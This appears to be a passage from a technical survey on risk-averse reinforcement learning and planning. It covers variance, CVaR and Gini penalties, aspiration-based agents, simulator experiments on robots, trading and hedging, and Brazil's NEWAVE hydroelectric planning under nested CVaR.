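An agent penalized for semi-variance can still refuse extra reward, even though semi-variance counts only outcomes below the mean. Extra reward on a lucky path raises the mean, so every bad outcome falls further short of it. Suppose half of all episodes give nothing and the mean is at least 20. Raising the mean by a small amount $x$ then raises the semi-variance by at least $20x$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty grows by at least $2x$, twice the gain, so the agent refuses the extra reward. Baier and colleagues construct such a problem for every positive $\lambda$.

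Mean absolute deviation is the average distance from the mean. It equals twice the average shortfall below the mean, because deviations above and below the mean balance. If extra reward on a lucky path raises the mean by $x$, and outcomes below the mean have probability $b$, the deviation grows by $2bx$. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the deviation, so it grows by $2\lambda b x$, which cannot exceed the gain $x$ when $\lambda$ is at most 1/2. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$, the penalty grows by $1.08x$, so the agent refuses the extra reward.

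The threshold method has no such limit on $\lambda$. The operator chooses a threshold $t$, and the agent maximises the mean of $G - \lambda\max(t-G,0)$. The threshold does not depend on the policy, so extra reward always raises the score. The agent needs to track its total reward only until that total reaches $t$. A fixed threshold for each step would also stop the agent from waiting beside the goal, but the operator would have to choose all the thresholds.

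Baier and colleagues tested this method on a model of a protocol that computers in a network use to elect a leader. The largest case had about 18 million states, or 240 million after adding the running total, and took about 40 minutes to solve. The method based on mean absolute deviation solved models with up to about 200,000 states in under 200 seconds.

Randomisation is a drawback for an operator who wants repeatable actions. In one example, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 40 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 100. With a semi-variance penalty weighted by $\lambda = 0.01$, the best policy gambles in about 21% of episodes.

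Piribauer and colleagues avoid these difficulties by setting a more modest goal. They show how to find a policy with the lowest variance among those with the highest mean total. The calculation takes polynomial time and gives a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, but the operator can't use it to trade a lower mean for a steadier total.

### Nested measures in two stopping problems

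*Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) solves two problems in which a nested planner decides when to stop waiting. In the first, a seller receives one offer per period and pays a fee for each period of waiting, while the best offer so far stays open. The seller should accept any offer at or above a critical level, which is the same level an ordinary planner would choose if the odds for future offers were worse.

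For example, suppose offers of 10, 20, 30 and 40 are equally likely and waiting costs 6. By their formula, a risk-neutral seller holds out for at least 30, while a more cautious seller accepts less and stops sooner. With nested CVaR at 0.8, the seller accepts 20 or more, and at 0.5 the seller accepts any offer.

The second problem, which uses illustrative numbers, concerns a patient who needs an organ transplant. Each month of waiting carries a 0.118% risk of death. A transplant carries a 9.2% risk of death, and survivors live another 610 months on average. The patient's expected remaining life is therefore about 847 months if they wait and 554 if they have the transplant immediately, so a risk-neutral planner waits.

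Çavuş and Ruszczyński then subtracted the average shortfall below the mean at every step, which is a coherent one-step measure. The value of life after a successful transplant fell to 515 months, and the best deterministic plan became an immediate transplant, though only narrowly, at about 425 months against 424 for waiting. The measure roughly doubles each risk of death, and a patient who waits faces that increase every month, which cuts the value of waiting in half. This is the compounding of caution described in the theory of nested measures, and here it leads the planner to choose the transplant even though its immediate risk is higher.

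With randomised policies allowed, the best policy waited with probability 0.9873 each month and otherwise chose the transplant, so two patients in the same condition could get different treatment. Çavuş and Ruszczyński prove that, for a class of one-step measures that includes CVaR, a deterministic policy can always match the best randomised one. An operator who wants repeatable actions should therefore check which one-step measure the planner uses.

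### Meeting a target instead of maximising

All the agents so far maximise some score. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) instead ask an agent to bring the expected total of one or more quantities into a range that the operator chooses. This range is part of the agent's instructions and does not depend on its policy.

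With a single quantity and a single target value, the method works as follows:

1. Work backwards to find the lowest and highest expected totals still achievable from each state and after each action.
2. Give each action its own target. This is the current target if the action can achieve it, and otherwise the nearest value that it can.
3. Choose one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it. Pick between them at random, with probabilities that make their average equal the current target. A single action is enough if its target matches exactly.
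4. When the next state is known, place the new target at the same relative position in that state's range as the action's target had in the action's range.

The method meets the target in expectation because each end of an action's range is an average over the possible next states. Once the immediate rewards are included, the point one third of the way along the action's range is therefore the average of the points one third of the way along the next states' ranges.

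Suppose a van should deliver five parcels on average. It can load 2, 4 or 6 parcels at a nearby depot, or try to reach a large hub and load 4, 8 or 12. It reaches the hub with probability 3/4 and otherwise delivers nothing. Trying for the hub therefore gives an average between $0.75 \times 4 = 3$ and $0.75 \times 12 = 9$, and the target of 5 is one third of the way along this range. The van's new target is one third of the way from 4 to 12, or about 6.67, if it reaches the hub, and 0 if it fails. The average of the new targets is $0.75 \times 6.67 = 5$, which matches the original target.

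At the hub, the van can meet its new target by loading 4 parcels with probability 1/3 and 8 with probability 2/3, or by loading 4 with probability 2/3 and 12 with probability 1/3. All these plans deliver five parcels on average, but they differ in how much the number delivered varies.

| Plan | Possible deliveries | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Depot, loading 4 or 6 with equal probability | 4, 6 | 1 |
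| Hub, loading 4 or 8 | 0, 4, 8 | 11 |
| Hub, loading 4 or 12 | 0, 4, 12 | 19 |

Meeting a target in expectation therefore does not guarantee steadiness. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing among actions using low variance of the total as a secondary criterion. A simple version is to favor actions whose targets are close to the current one. A more accurate version is to calculate the variance of the remaining total, which requires knowing the policy for later steps.

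They don't want the agent to pursue every secondary criterion to its limit. For safety criteria, such as staying close to a default policy, they recommend choosing better-scoring actions with higher probability instead of always taking the best one. They argue that a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. However, random choices reduce the kinds of stability considered here, since they make the agent's actions less repeatable and can raise the variance of the total.

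Aspiration-based planning resembles satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting any result that is good enough. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has objected that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, since a maximiser also achieves at least the required amount. In the van example, an agent that must deliver at least five parcels on average may drive to the hub every time and load 12, for an average of nine.

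The reply is that a target with an upper limit rules this out, because a total of nine misses a target of five. Dima and colleagues add that even an agent that starts with no effective upper limit may end up with one. Their method passes a range of acceptable totals from state to state, and the range can shrink until its top is below the maximum possible total.

The reply works against maximising the total itself, but it gives less protection if the operator sets the target close to the maximum. The shrinking depends on the problem, and the guarantee requires a correct model. With a wrong model, the agent could follow the method exactly and still miss the target on average.

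### What exact solutions can and cannot settle

Training can hide a flaw in the objective, as it did with the two pointless moves beside the goal. When Cacciamani and colleagues used neural networks on the grid, the trained agents did not make these moves, because the training algorithm had trouble finding such small improvements. The researchers suggest that imperfect training may therefore be useful in practice. But an operator who had seen only the trained agents would have thought the objective sound, and a better training algorithm could later bring the moves back.

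Some of the odd behaviour may also be rare. Baier and colleagues built their counterexamples to make the agent refuse reward, and they leave it to future work to test whether the better penalties produce sensible behaviour in realistic cases.

Knowing the model doesn't always make an exact solution available. Piribauer and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any policy can reach a given variance-penalised score is EXPTIME-hard, so the computing time must grow exponentially in the worst case. Xia and Yu tested their algorithm for the same kind of objective on three problems of fixed length. It found the best policy for investing and for managing a queue, but only locally optimal policies for managing an inventory.

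## Experiments with agents trained in simulators

Training in a simulator lets researchers study tasks too large to solve exactly. However, the results depend on both the training algorithm and the risk criterion, and many experiments change both at once.

### Simulated robots

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested a per-step penalty with a common target. They used eight standard tasks in which a simulated robot balances, runs, swims or reaches for something, and added random noise to every action because otherwise only the starting position would vary. They combined mean-variance policy iteration with TD3, a risk-neutral algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, and compared the result with plain TD3. Each agent trained for a million steps, in ten independent runs, then completed 100 test episodes.

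They also tested their own PPO-based version of TRVO, the older trust-region method of Bisi and colleagues. The table shows the change in return relative to plain TD3, with a penalty weight of 1.

| Task | Mean, penalty with TD3 | Variance, penalty with TD3 | Mean, TRVO | Variance, TRVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | −25% | −57% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% | −87% | −92% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% | −61% | 0% |
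| Ant | −53% | −96% | −85% | −97% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | −7% | +18% |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | +1% | −41% | −17% | +365% |
| Reacher | −1% | 0% | −12% | +102% |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0% | 0% | −1% | about +30 million % |

The best evidence for the penalty comes from Hopper, a one-legged robot. The large falls in variance on the running tasks are harder to interpret, because a robot that does less also has a less variable return. On HalfCheetah, shrinking every return to 56% of its former size would cut the variance by 69% without making the robot steadier relative to its mean return. The actual fall in variance was larger, and the standard deviation as a share of the mean dropped by about three quarters. On Walker2d, that share dropped by only about a quarter, while the robot lost more than half of its mean return.

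Inverted Pendulum shows a limit of the method. A cart balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 at every step until the pole falls, so the return varies only with the length of the episode, which a per-step penalty does not measure. The huge percentage for TRVO suggests that the plain TD3 agent's return hardly varied, so the variation from even a few falls would look enormous by comparison.

TRVO's results do not isolate the effect of its penalty either, because TRVO also uses a different training algorithm from plain TD3. Zhang and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over TRVO to TD3's advantage over PPO. Including a plain PPO agent in the table would have shown how much of the extra variance came from the penalty.

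Results at other penalty weights also suggest that training was imperfect. At a weight of 0.5, the penalised Hopper agent had a 27% higher mean return than plain TD3, although plain TD3 was trained to maximise the mean. On Swimmer, the variance of the return fell by 69% at a weight of 0.5 but by only 13% at a weight of 2. The penalty acts on step rewards, so a higher weight need not reduce the variance of the return further, but an operator could not have predicted this pattern.

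Older methods that penalise the variance of the whole return did much worse. Even after extensive tuning, they learned almost nothing on these tasks, apart from one method on Reacher. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the updates in two of these methods were too noisy because they contain the square of the whole return. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) belongs with these methods rather than the per-step penalties because it also penalises the spread of returns.

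For the robot experiments, Zhang and colleagues mainly reported the variance of the return. They also plotted a score based on the mean and variance of step rewards, and their method generally scored better than TRVO. Those plots leave out plain TD3, so they do not show whether the penalty made step rewards steadier. The test episodes had the same action noise as training.

### Trading

Bisi and colleagues measured step rewards directly in 2019. In their first task, an investor holds an asset with a fixed interest rate and can buy another that may default and whose interest rate switches at random. The step reward is the change in the investor's liquid holdings. They compared a simple gradient method that penalises reward volatility with an older method that penalises the variance of the return. For a given mean return, the two methods reached almost the same return variance, but the first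 had lower reward volatility. This matches the one-way bound between the two measures.

Their second task used daily prices of the S&P 500 share index from the 1980s to 2019. In each 50-day episode, the agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out of the market, and it paid a fee for changing position. TRVO had lower reward volatility for a given mean return than an agent that maximised an exponential utility of each step's reward. The utility agent also became unstable when its risk aversion was high. Both agents used trust-region training, so this comparison isolates the risk criterion better than the robot experiments do.

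Bisi and colleagues left tests on data unlike the training data to future work. Their results therefore do not show whether an agent would stay steady in a kind of market crash that was not in its training data.

### When a larger reward keeps the agent from the goal

A per-step penalty can also stop an agent from doing its task at all. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, attribute this to the way variance depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so the same penalty weight produces a more cautious plan. Halving the weight undoes this, but a change in a single reward is harder to correct for.

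They demonstrated this in a small maze where each step gives −1 and reaching the goal gives a fixed positive reward $g$. The shortest route crosses a cell with a random reward of −15, −1 or 13, which averages −1. A longer route avoids that cell, so its return has no variance. But its reward volatility around a common target still depends on $g$. For ten steps of −1 followed by the goal, without discounting,

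$$\nu^2 = \frac{10\,(g+1)^2}{121}.$$

This is 10 when the goal reward is 10, about 36 when it is 20, and about 139 when it is 40, although the route is risk-free in all three cases.

With a penalty weight of 0.2, mean-variance policy iteration found the safe route when the goal reward was 20 but not when it was 40. If it starts from an agent that wanders until the episode ends after 100 steps, the initial target is about −0.1, because the discounted average also counts zero rewards after the episode ends. With this target, the penalty turns a goal reward of 20 into about −61 and a goal reward of 40 into about −282, while an ordinary step counts as −1.16.

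| Goal reward | Modified value of the safe route | Modified value of wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −72 | −111 |
| 40 | −290 | −111 |

Luo and colleagues say the modified reward hinders learning here. But when the goal reward is 40, wandering also scores higher than the safe route under the original objective, so even a perfect planner would avoid the goal. By the same arithmetic, the agent would prefer the safe route to wandering at any penalty weight below about 0.08, but the lowest weight they tried was 0.2. The maze therefore shows that raising a riskless reward can force an operator to look for a new penalty weight.

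Giving each step its own target would solve the problem on this route, because the goal reward arrives at a known step and would equal that step's target. It would not help when the arrival time is uncertain, as the exact solutions with an agent waiting beside its goal showed.

Methods that penalise the variance of the return also did worse in the maze when the goal reward rose to 40. The safe route still had no return variance, so the problem here was in the training rather than the objective. The updates depend on the square of the return, so larger returns make them noisier.

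### Gini deviation as an alternative

Luo and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the return's Gini deviation, a measure of spread based on the distance between two draws. Doubling all rewards also doubles the Gini deviation, so the best plan stays the same.

Their training method collects a batch of episodes and sorts them by return, because Gini deviation depends on ranks. If $q(u)$ is the return that a fraction $u$ of episodes fall below, the objective is

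$$E[G] - \lambda D(G) = \int_0^1 q(u)\,\big[1 - \lambda(2u-1)\big]\,du,$$

where $D$ is the Gini deviation. At $\lambda = 1$, the worst return has a weight of 2 and the best has a weight of 0. The objective then equals the average of the worse of two independent episodes. Up to this point no weight is negative, so a higher return never lowers the score, and the agent has no reason to refuse reward after good luck. In the maze, however, Luo and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.2$, which gives the best twelfth of returns a negative weight.

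The Gini agent learned the safe route with both goal rewards. It also did well in a simulated moon landing, where landing successfully earns a reward of 100 and landing on the right adds a random reward with a standard deviation of 90. Its return was similar to a risk-neutral agent's, and it landed more often on the left, where the reward was certain. The variance-based methods did not learn to land reliably. With a weight of 0.2 and a target near zero, a per-step penalty turns the landing reward of 100 into about −1,900.

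The per-step penalty did better on three robot tasks in which Luo and colleagues added random rewards in one region. The agent trained with it learned to avoid the region in all three, which makes sense because the risk there comes from individual steps. In two other tasks, the noise decreased as the robot moved forward, and only the Gini agent clearly learned to keep moving.

These experiments measured the spread of returns and how often agents entered the risky areas. Luo and colleagues trained new agents for each set of rewards, so the results do not show how a trained agent behaves when its rewards change. Gini training needs more data per update, and these tests used batches of 10 to 50 episodes.

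### Agents trained on nested measures

Training on a nested measure requires estimating the risk of the next step in every state. A single observed step gives little information about the worst outcomes, so Coache and Jaimungal simulate 1,000 possible next steps from each sampled state and calculate the one-step risk from them. One neural network learns to predict the resulting values, and another adjusts the policy to reduce the predicted risk. This requires a lot of computation and a simulator that can restart from any state.

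They tried the method on three tasks:

- **Trading.** An agent trades an asset whose price tends to return to its average. With nested CVaR at 0.2, it waited for larger price swings before it traded. Its final wealth varied less than a risk-neutral agent's, and it had fewer large losses.
- **Hedging.** An agent sells an option, which obliges it to pay out if a share price rises, and offsets the risk by trading the share ten times in a month. More cautious agents had less variable final profits.
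- **Avoiding a cliff.** A rover crosses rough ground beside a cliff. More cautious agents kept further away from the edge and had fewer very bad returns.

The rover's actions had a fixed random component, so training could change only the direction it aimed. It was safer because it took a different route, not because its actions were more repeatable. In all three tasks, Coache and Jaimungal measured the final result over thousands of episodes simulated under the training conditions, but not the variance of step rewards. They note that policy-gradient training on a dynamic risk measure may not find the best policy.

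*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) reduces the computation by using a risk measure that needs only a few samples. The measure is the worst value among $N$ sampled next states, averaged over repeated draws. It equals the ordinary mean when $N = 1$ and, when $N = 2$, the mean minus the Gini deviation, applied at each step instead of once to the whole return.

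This measure is milder than nested CVaR at 1/2. If a step's reward is +1 or −1 with equal odds, the worse of two draws is −1 three quarters of the time, so the step is worth −0.5. Ten independent steps are worth −5, compared with −10 under nested CVaR.

Their algorithm learns weights for a few features of states and actions, so it does not need a separate value for each state. They proved a limit on its regret, which is the total amount by which its policies fall short of the best policy during training. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the limit grows roughly in proportion to

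$$(1 + N + N^2 + \dots + N^{H-1})\sqrt{K}.$$

For eight steps, the factor in brackets is 8 when $N = 1$ and 255 when $N = 2$, so guaranteeing the same average regret per episode would take about 1,000 times as many episodes when $N = 2$. This is an upper limit, and actual training may be much faster. But Ruszczyński and Zhang cite an earlier result for the entropic measure showing that exponential growth with the number of steps is unavoidable in general. The growth comes from the same compounding that makes nested measures cautious.

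In one of their tests, an agent assigns eight workers to eight jobs as the jobs arrive. After 5,000 training episodes with $N = 1$, a version of the algorithm that usually reuses earlier choices performed about as well as the full version in half the training time. Since $N = 1$ is risk-neutral, this result supports the learning method but doesn't show whether caution helps.

### A year of hedging

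In *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, Zhang and Godin (2026) compared nested and static CVaR on the same task. An agent sells an option on four US bank stocks for about 12 dollars and trades the stocks every day for a year to offset the risk. Each trade costs 0.1% of its value. The price simulator is based on ten years of daily returns.

Zhang and Godin use a scoring function to avoid simulating many next steps from each state. A network can learn the mean from single observations because the mean minimises the average squared error. Similarly, some scoring functions have their lowest average at CVaR together with its cut-off point, so a network can learn both from one observed next step at a time. Zhang and Godin trained six nested agents at each CVaR level, each with a different scoring function. The table gives the range across these six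 agents, in dollars, over 10,000 test paths. The last two columns show the average loss over the worst fraction of paths, where the CVaR level sets the fraction.

| CVaR level | Mean profit, nested | Mean profit, static | Standard deviation, nested | Standard deviation, static | Worst-case loss, nested | Worst-case loss, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | −1.2 to −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 to 4.6 | 3.8 |
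| 5% | −1.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 to 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 2.5% | −1.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 2.7 | 6.3 to 6.9 | 4.8 |
| 1% | −2.4 to −1.4 | 0.2 | 2.7 to 3.2 | 4.1 | 8.8 to 11.0 | 9.4 |

The nested agents' final profits varied less but were lower on average. At the 5% level, they earned about 1.3 dollars less on average than the static agent, or 11% of the option's price, and their worst results were also worse. This is consistent with the theory, because nesting does not minimise the tail of the total. Greater caution made the final profit more variable, with the standard deviation rising from below 2 to about 3 as the CVaR level fell from 5% to 1%.

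At the 1% level, four of the six nested agents beat the static agent on the static agent's own criterion. A perfectly trained static agent could lose this way only through chance differences in the test paths. Learning from the worst 1% of cases is difficult because there are so few, and even the 10,000 test paths include only 100. The comparison used a fixed random seed, so it does not measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

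The static agent might also do better if it knew its running cash balance, which neither type of agent could see. The best static plan can depend on how much the agent has already lost. Nested agents don't need the balance, because adding a known amount to every outcome doesn't change their choices.

Zhang and Godin found that the ranking reversed for options closer to expiry. The nested agents had lower risk, and the static agent's risk grew as the time to expiry shrank. Time consistency should bring this advantage. The test paths in the table came from the same model as the training paths, and the results are for the final profit, not daily changes.

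None of these studies compares nested risk measures with per-step penalties. Coache and Jaimungal compare agents trained on nested measures with risk-neutral agents, while Zhang and Godin compare them with agents trained on static measures. The experiments on per-step penalties compare them with risk-neutral agents and other variance, Gini or utility methods. Hedging would suit a direct test because both daily and final profits matter to a bank. Researchers could train both kinds of agent with the same algorithm and several random seeds, then test them in market conditions that differ from the training data.

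### Penalising unpredictable actions

The risk criteria in these experiments do not reward repeatable actions for their own sake, and some training methods encourage varied ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents trained with older return-variance methods a small bonus for randomness to help them explore. Zhang and Godin trained their nested agents with random actions but tested them with the average action. These training and testing choices can affect repeatability more directly than the risk criterion does.

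Penalising the entropy of an agent's actions is a direct way to make them more predictable. A choice with probabilities $p_i$ has an entropy of $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, which is 1 when the agent is equally likely to take either of two roads and 0 when it always takes the same one. The entropy rate of a trajectory is the average number of bits that each new step adds, given the steps before it. If two roads have the same reward and lead to the same place, any positive penalty on entropy makes a fixed choice better than a random one.

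If the penalty also covers the states an agent visits, it discourages the agent from entering unpredictable surroundings. Suppose one road always gives a reward of 5, while another averages 5.5 but has an even chance of a diversion, which is one bit of uncertainty. An agent penalized more than 0.5 per bit takes the first road, giving up some average reward for a predictable journey.

Penalties on jerky movement, as in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, have a different effect. Suppose a robot steers left (−1) or right (+1) at each of ten steps, with the same reward either way. A simple smoothness penalty is the sum of the squared changes between successive actions.

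| Steering pattern | Total squared change | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0 bits |
| Right and left in strict alternation | 36 | 0 bits |
| One side chosen by a coin toss each morning, then kept all day | 0 | 1 bit |
| A new coin toss at every step | 18 on average | 10 bits |

The smoothness penalty is no higher for the morning coin toss than for always steering right, while the entropy penalty allows the robot to swing from side to side as long as it does so predictably. A smoothness penalty is therefore the one to use for reducing motor wear, and an entropy penalty is more useful when people need to know which side the robot will pass them on.

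## Observation: planners with nested risk measures in daily use

Since September 2013, Brazil has used a nested form of CVaR to plan how it generates electricity. The planning program, NEWAVE, calculates a policy by optimisation and is not a learning agent. Engineers specify its costs and give it a statistical model of river flows.

### Fuel now or water later

Hydroelectric plants made up 69% of Brazil's generating capacity at the end of 2013 (Maceira, 2015, *Stochastic Optimization as a Supporting Tool to Analyze the Performance*). Every month, the grid operator has to decide how much demand to meet by using stored water and how much by burning fuel. If it uses the water and the rains then fail, it has to run its most expensive plants or cut off customers. If it burns fuel and the rains are heavy, the reservoirs overflow and it has wasted the fuel.

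NEWAVE plans five years ahead in monthly steps. Its costs are mainly fuel and a charge for unmet demand. It passes an estimate of the value of stored water to a second program, DECOMP, which plans by the week. Until August 2013, NEWAVE minimised expected cost. Since then, it has minimised this month's cost plus

$$(1-\lambda)\,E[C] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[C],$$

where $C$ is the cost from next month onwards, so the worst cases are the most expensive ones. Brazilian officials write the two settings as a pair, so 15/40 means $\alpha = 15\%$ and $\lambda = 40\%$.

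Diniz, Vasconcellos and colleagues at Cepel, the research centre that develops NEWAVE, confirm in *Risk-Averse Storage Level Surface (SAR) Applied to Hydrothermal Generation Planning* (2015) that the measure is nested. For a given state of the reservoirs, NEWAVE solves the next month's problem under each river-flow scenario and gives the most expensive scenarios extra weight in the value it passes back to the month before. The official review of the settings, CT PMO/PLD's *Avaliação do nível de aversão ao risco nos modelos computacionais* (2026), writes the objective as if CVaR applied once to the total cost, but its annex describes the same weighting at each stage.

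With the pair 15/40, each scenario in the worst 15% counts for $0.6 + 0.4/0.15 \approx 3.27$ times its probability, and every other scenario counts for 0.6 times its probability. The planner therefore acts as if the worst 15% of outcomes had a 49% chance each month. The extra weight compounds, so six months in a row in the worst 15% count for about 1,200 times their probability if the months are independent.

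### Changes to the settings

Maceira, Marzano and colleagues (2014) report in *Application of CVaR risk aversion approach in the expansion and operation planning* that CVaR has been used officially for dispatch, electricity prices and decisions about new plants since September 2013. The settings have changed several times since. The last column is calculated from the formula above.

| In force | α | λ | Weight of a worst-case scenario relative to its probability |
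|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 50% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 2019 | 50% | 40% | 1.40 |
| From 2023 | 25% | 35% | 2.05 |
| From January 2025 | 15% | 40% | 3.27 |

Officials did not intend the last change to be a large increase in caution, although it looks like one. In January 2025 the operator also switched from a version of NEWAVE that grouped reservoirs to a newer "hybrid" version. Officials judged 15/40 in the new version equivalent to 25/35 in the old one, which Brazil still uses to plan new plants. CT PMO/PLD, the technical committee behind the review, found that 25/45, 20/40 and 15/40 led to similar fuel costs in a simulated dry period. An operator therefore can't tell from the settings alone how cautious a planner will be.

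### Replaying the dry years of 2012 to 2014

Brazil's reservoirs ran low between 2012 and 2014, and CVaR was in force for only the last part of that period. CPAMP is a government commission that oversees the sector's computer models. Its *Consolidação das Propostas de Aprimoramentos metodológicos e Avaliação da parametrização do CVaR* (2019) examines what would have happened if the country had adopted CVaR in January 2012. CPAMP's analysts ran NEWAVE and DECOMP in sequence through the three years, carrying the simulated reservoir levels forward each week. The table compares the actual record with the simulation at 50/40, the CVaR parameters in force in 2019.

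| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cost, actual (billion reais) | 9.5 | 21.0 | 33.1 |
| Fuel cost, simulated (billion reais) | 8.9 | 8.4 | 22.9 |
| Reservoirs at end of November, actual | 34% | 40% | 19% |
| Reservoirs at end of November, simulated | 52% | 56% | 36% |
| Average price, actual (reais per MWh) | 167 | 263 | 690 |
| Average price, simulated (reais per MWh) | 281 | 229 | 521 |

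The simulated planner burned more fuel early in 2012, which raised prices that year and saved water for later. Over the three years, fuel cost 40 billion reais instead of 64 billion.

CVaR can't account for the whole difference. The real operator overrode its models in those years to burn extra fuel, whereas the simulation allowed no overrides and used a newer model of the reservoirs. Running the simulation again with λ = 0 would have isolated the effect of risk aversion. The choice of years also matters, because saving water helps in a drought but wastes fuel in wet years, so this test is a poor guide to the average cost.

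CPAMP also varied λ after adding other improvements to the planner. Even in these dry years, making the planner more cautious by raising λ from 30% to 45% increased the three-year fuel cost from 37 to 48 billion reais, but it also left the reservoirs 42% full in November 2014 instead of 34%.

The simulated costs were not clearly steadier either. Simulated average prices varied less from year to year than actual prices, but simulated fuel costs rose 2.7-fold between 2013 and 2014, while actual fuel costs rose 1.6-fold.

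### Comparison with a risk-neutral planner

In *Risk neutral and risk averse Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming method* (2013), Shapiro, Tekaya and colleagues developed risk-averse versions of NEWAVE's algorithm and presented case studies on the Brazilian system. In *Risk Neutral Reformulation Approach to Risk Averse Stochastic Programming* (2020), Liu and Shapiro used a model of the same system to answer a common complaint that nested objectives are hard to interpret.

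Liu and Shapiro's model had 120 monthly steps with 100 possible river-flow outcomes at each, and they set α to 5% and λ to 20%. They ran the nested planner for 3,000 rounds of calculation and counted how often each outcome was among the five most expensive for its month. In most months, the same three outcomes were nearly always on the list. They then raised the probability of the five outcomes most often on each month's list to 4.8 times its original value and solved an ordinary expected-cost problem with the new probabilities. Across 3,000 sampled scenarios, the two planners made similar decisions and had similar costs.

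In this system, nested CVaR therefore roughly amounts to planning with the same set of worse odds whatever the state of the reservoirs. Both planners are about equally cautious, so comparing them does not show how much the caution costs.

Stronger caution also made the problem harder to solve. When Liu and Shapiro raised λ to 50%, the standard method's lower bound on the minimum cost was little more than half the bound they got by sampling bad outcomes more often. A planner that stops calculating too early may therefore follow a different policy from the one its risk measure implies.

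### How officials chose 15/40 for 2027

CMSE, a government committee that monitors the electricity supply, must review the settings by 20 May each year. For 2027, it asked to keep the same level of caution. CT PMO/PLD then kept α at 15% and tested values of λ from 30% to 50% in four simulated versions of 2026. River flows were at 60% or 80% of their long-term average, and the reservoirs started either low, as in January 2021, or fuller, as in January 2025.

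For each pair, the committee compared the fuel-burning generation that the planner chose on its own with the amount required by reference curves for reservoir levels. On average, the planner chose just over 100% of the required amount at 15/35 and about 106% at 15/40. The reference curves also reflect a judgement about risk, since the operator builds them from a very dry scenario.

A setting of 15/35 would have been enough to meet the 100% target. *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco dos modelos*, the Ministério de Minas e Energia's announcement of June 2026, explains that CMSE kept 15/40 because it best matched the caution already in force. The decision is therefore evidence that officials were satisfied with the current level of caution, not that 15/40 performs best.

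The simulations also estimate the cost of more caution. With river flows at 80% of average and fuller reservoirs, going from 15/30 to 15/50 added about 890 megawatts of fuel-burning generation on average. It raised the marginal cost of electricity in the Southeast by 147 reais per MWh but left the reservoirs only two percentage points fuller at the end. Across the four scenarios, annual costs to consumers differed by about 4.6 to 16.8 billion reais between the most and least cautious pairs.

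### Overrides and minimum reservoir levels

Manual overrides continued after Brazil adopted CVaR. Five years later, in September and October 2018, CMSE ordered plants to burn fuel when the models had not scheduled it, and it did so again in February 2019. Consumers pay for such orders through a separate charge, which came to 11.6 billion reais from 2012 to 2014. The charge was almost zero in CPAMP's simulation, but only because the analysts had ruled out overrides.

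Since 2020, NEWAVE has therefore also had minimum reservoir levels. If a group of reservoirs falls below its minimum, NEWAVE adds a penalty of about the cost of the most expensive fuel-burning plant, which makes it cheaper to run every other plant first. The minimum for the main reservoirs in the Southeast is now 20%, up from the 10% that CPAMP originally proposed. For 2027, the minimums are 30% in the South, 23.1% in the Northeast and 27.8% in the North.

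These limits address a danger that CVaR can't account for because the model assigns it no cost. At very low levels, the operator may lose control over the flow of water between reservoirs.

Minimum levels and better sampling of river flows may also have done more than λ to prevent shortages. When CPAMP recalculated the plan for November 2012 with both, the expected cost of shortages fell by about a billion reais at every λ from 20% to 50%.

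The Ministério de Minas e Energia says that the charge for overrides has fallen sharply in recent years, and partly credits the current CVaR settings. This is plausible, but the minimum levels and the planning model changed over the same period. The number of interventions also depends on problems unrelated to drought. On 7 June 2026, for example, the operator used an emergency plan for the first time to cut a gigawatt of output from small local generators, because they were producing too much power for a holiday weekend.

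### Plans that change from one run to the next

Customers and plant owners also want prices and fuel use to be predictable. *On the Solution Variability Reduction of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (Pereira Soares, 2015) found that the usual models of river flow cause undesirable variation in both, even when the policy is risk-averse. CPAMP described three episodes of large price swings between 2017 and 2019 and traced most of the volatility to updates of the river-flow data. Neither of the two remedies it tested helped.

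Some of the variation comes from the calculation itself. CPAMP's analysts planned November 2012 eleven times, changing only the random seed that generates DECOMP's river-flow scenarios. The marginal cost in the Southeast ranged from 674 to 699 reais per MWh. A better method of choosing scenarios cut the standard deviation from 8.9 to 4.9 with the same risk measure.

A larger error appeared in August 2017, after the operator increased the model's reservoir groups from 9 to 12. Planned costs suddenly dropped in the fourth month, and the planner burned less fuel. Cepel found that the random draw had included extremely wet scenarios with a probability of about 0.27%. An operator who wants repeatable plans should check the sampling before adjusting the risk settings.

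### What thirteen years of use can show

Brazil's record shows that a nested risk measure is practical for a national power system, but it provides much less evidence about rare disasters. A drought that occurs on average once in 20 years has about a 51% chance of not occurring in 13 years, so 13 years without severe shortages would be weak evidence that the planner handles such droughts well.

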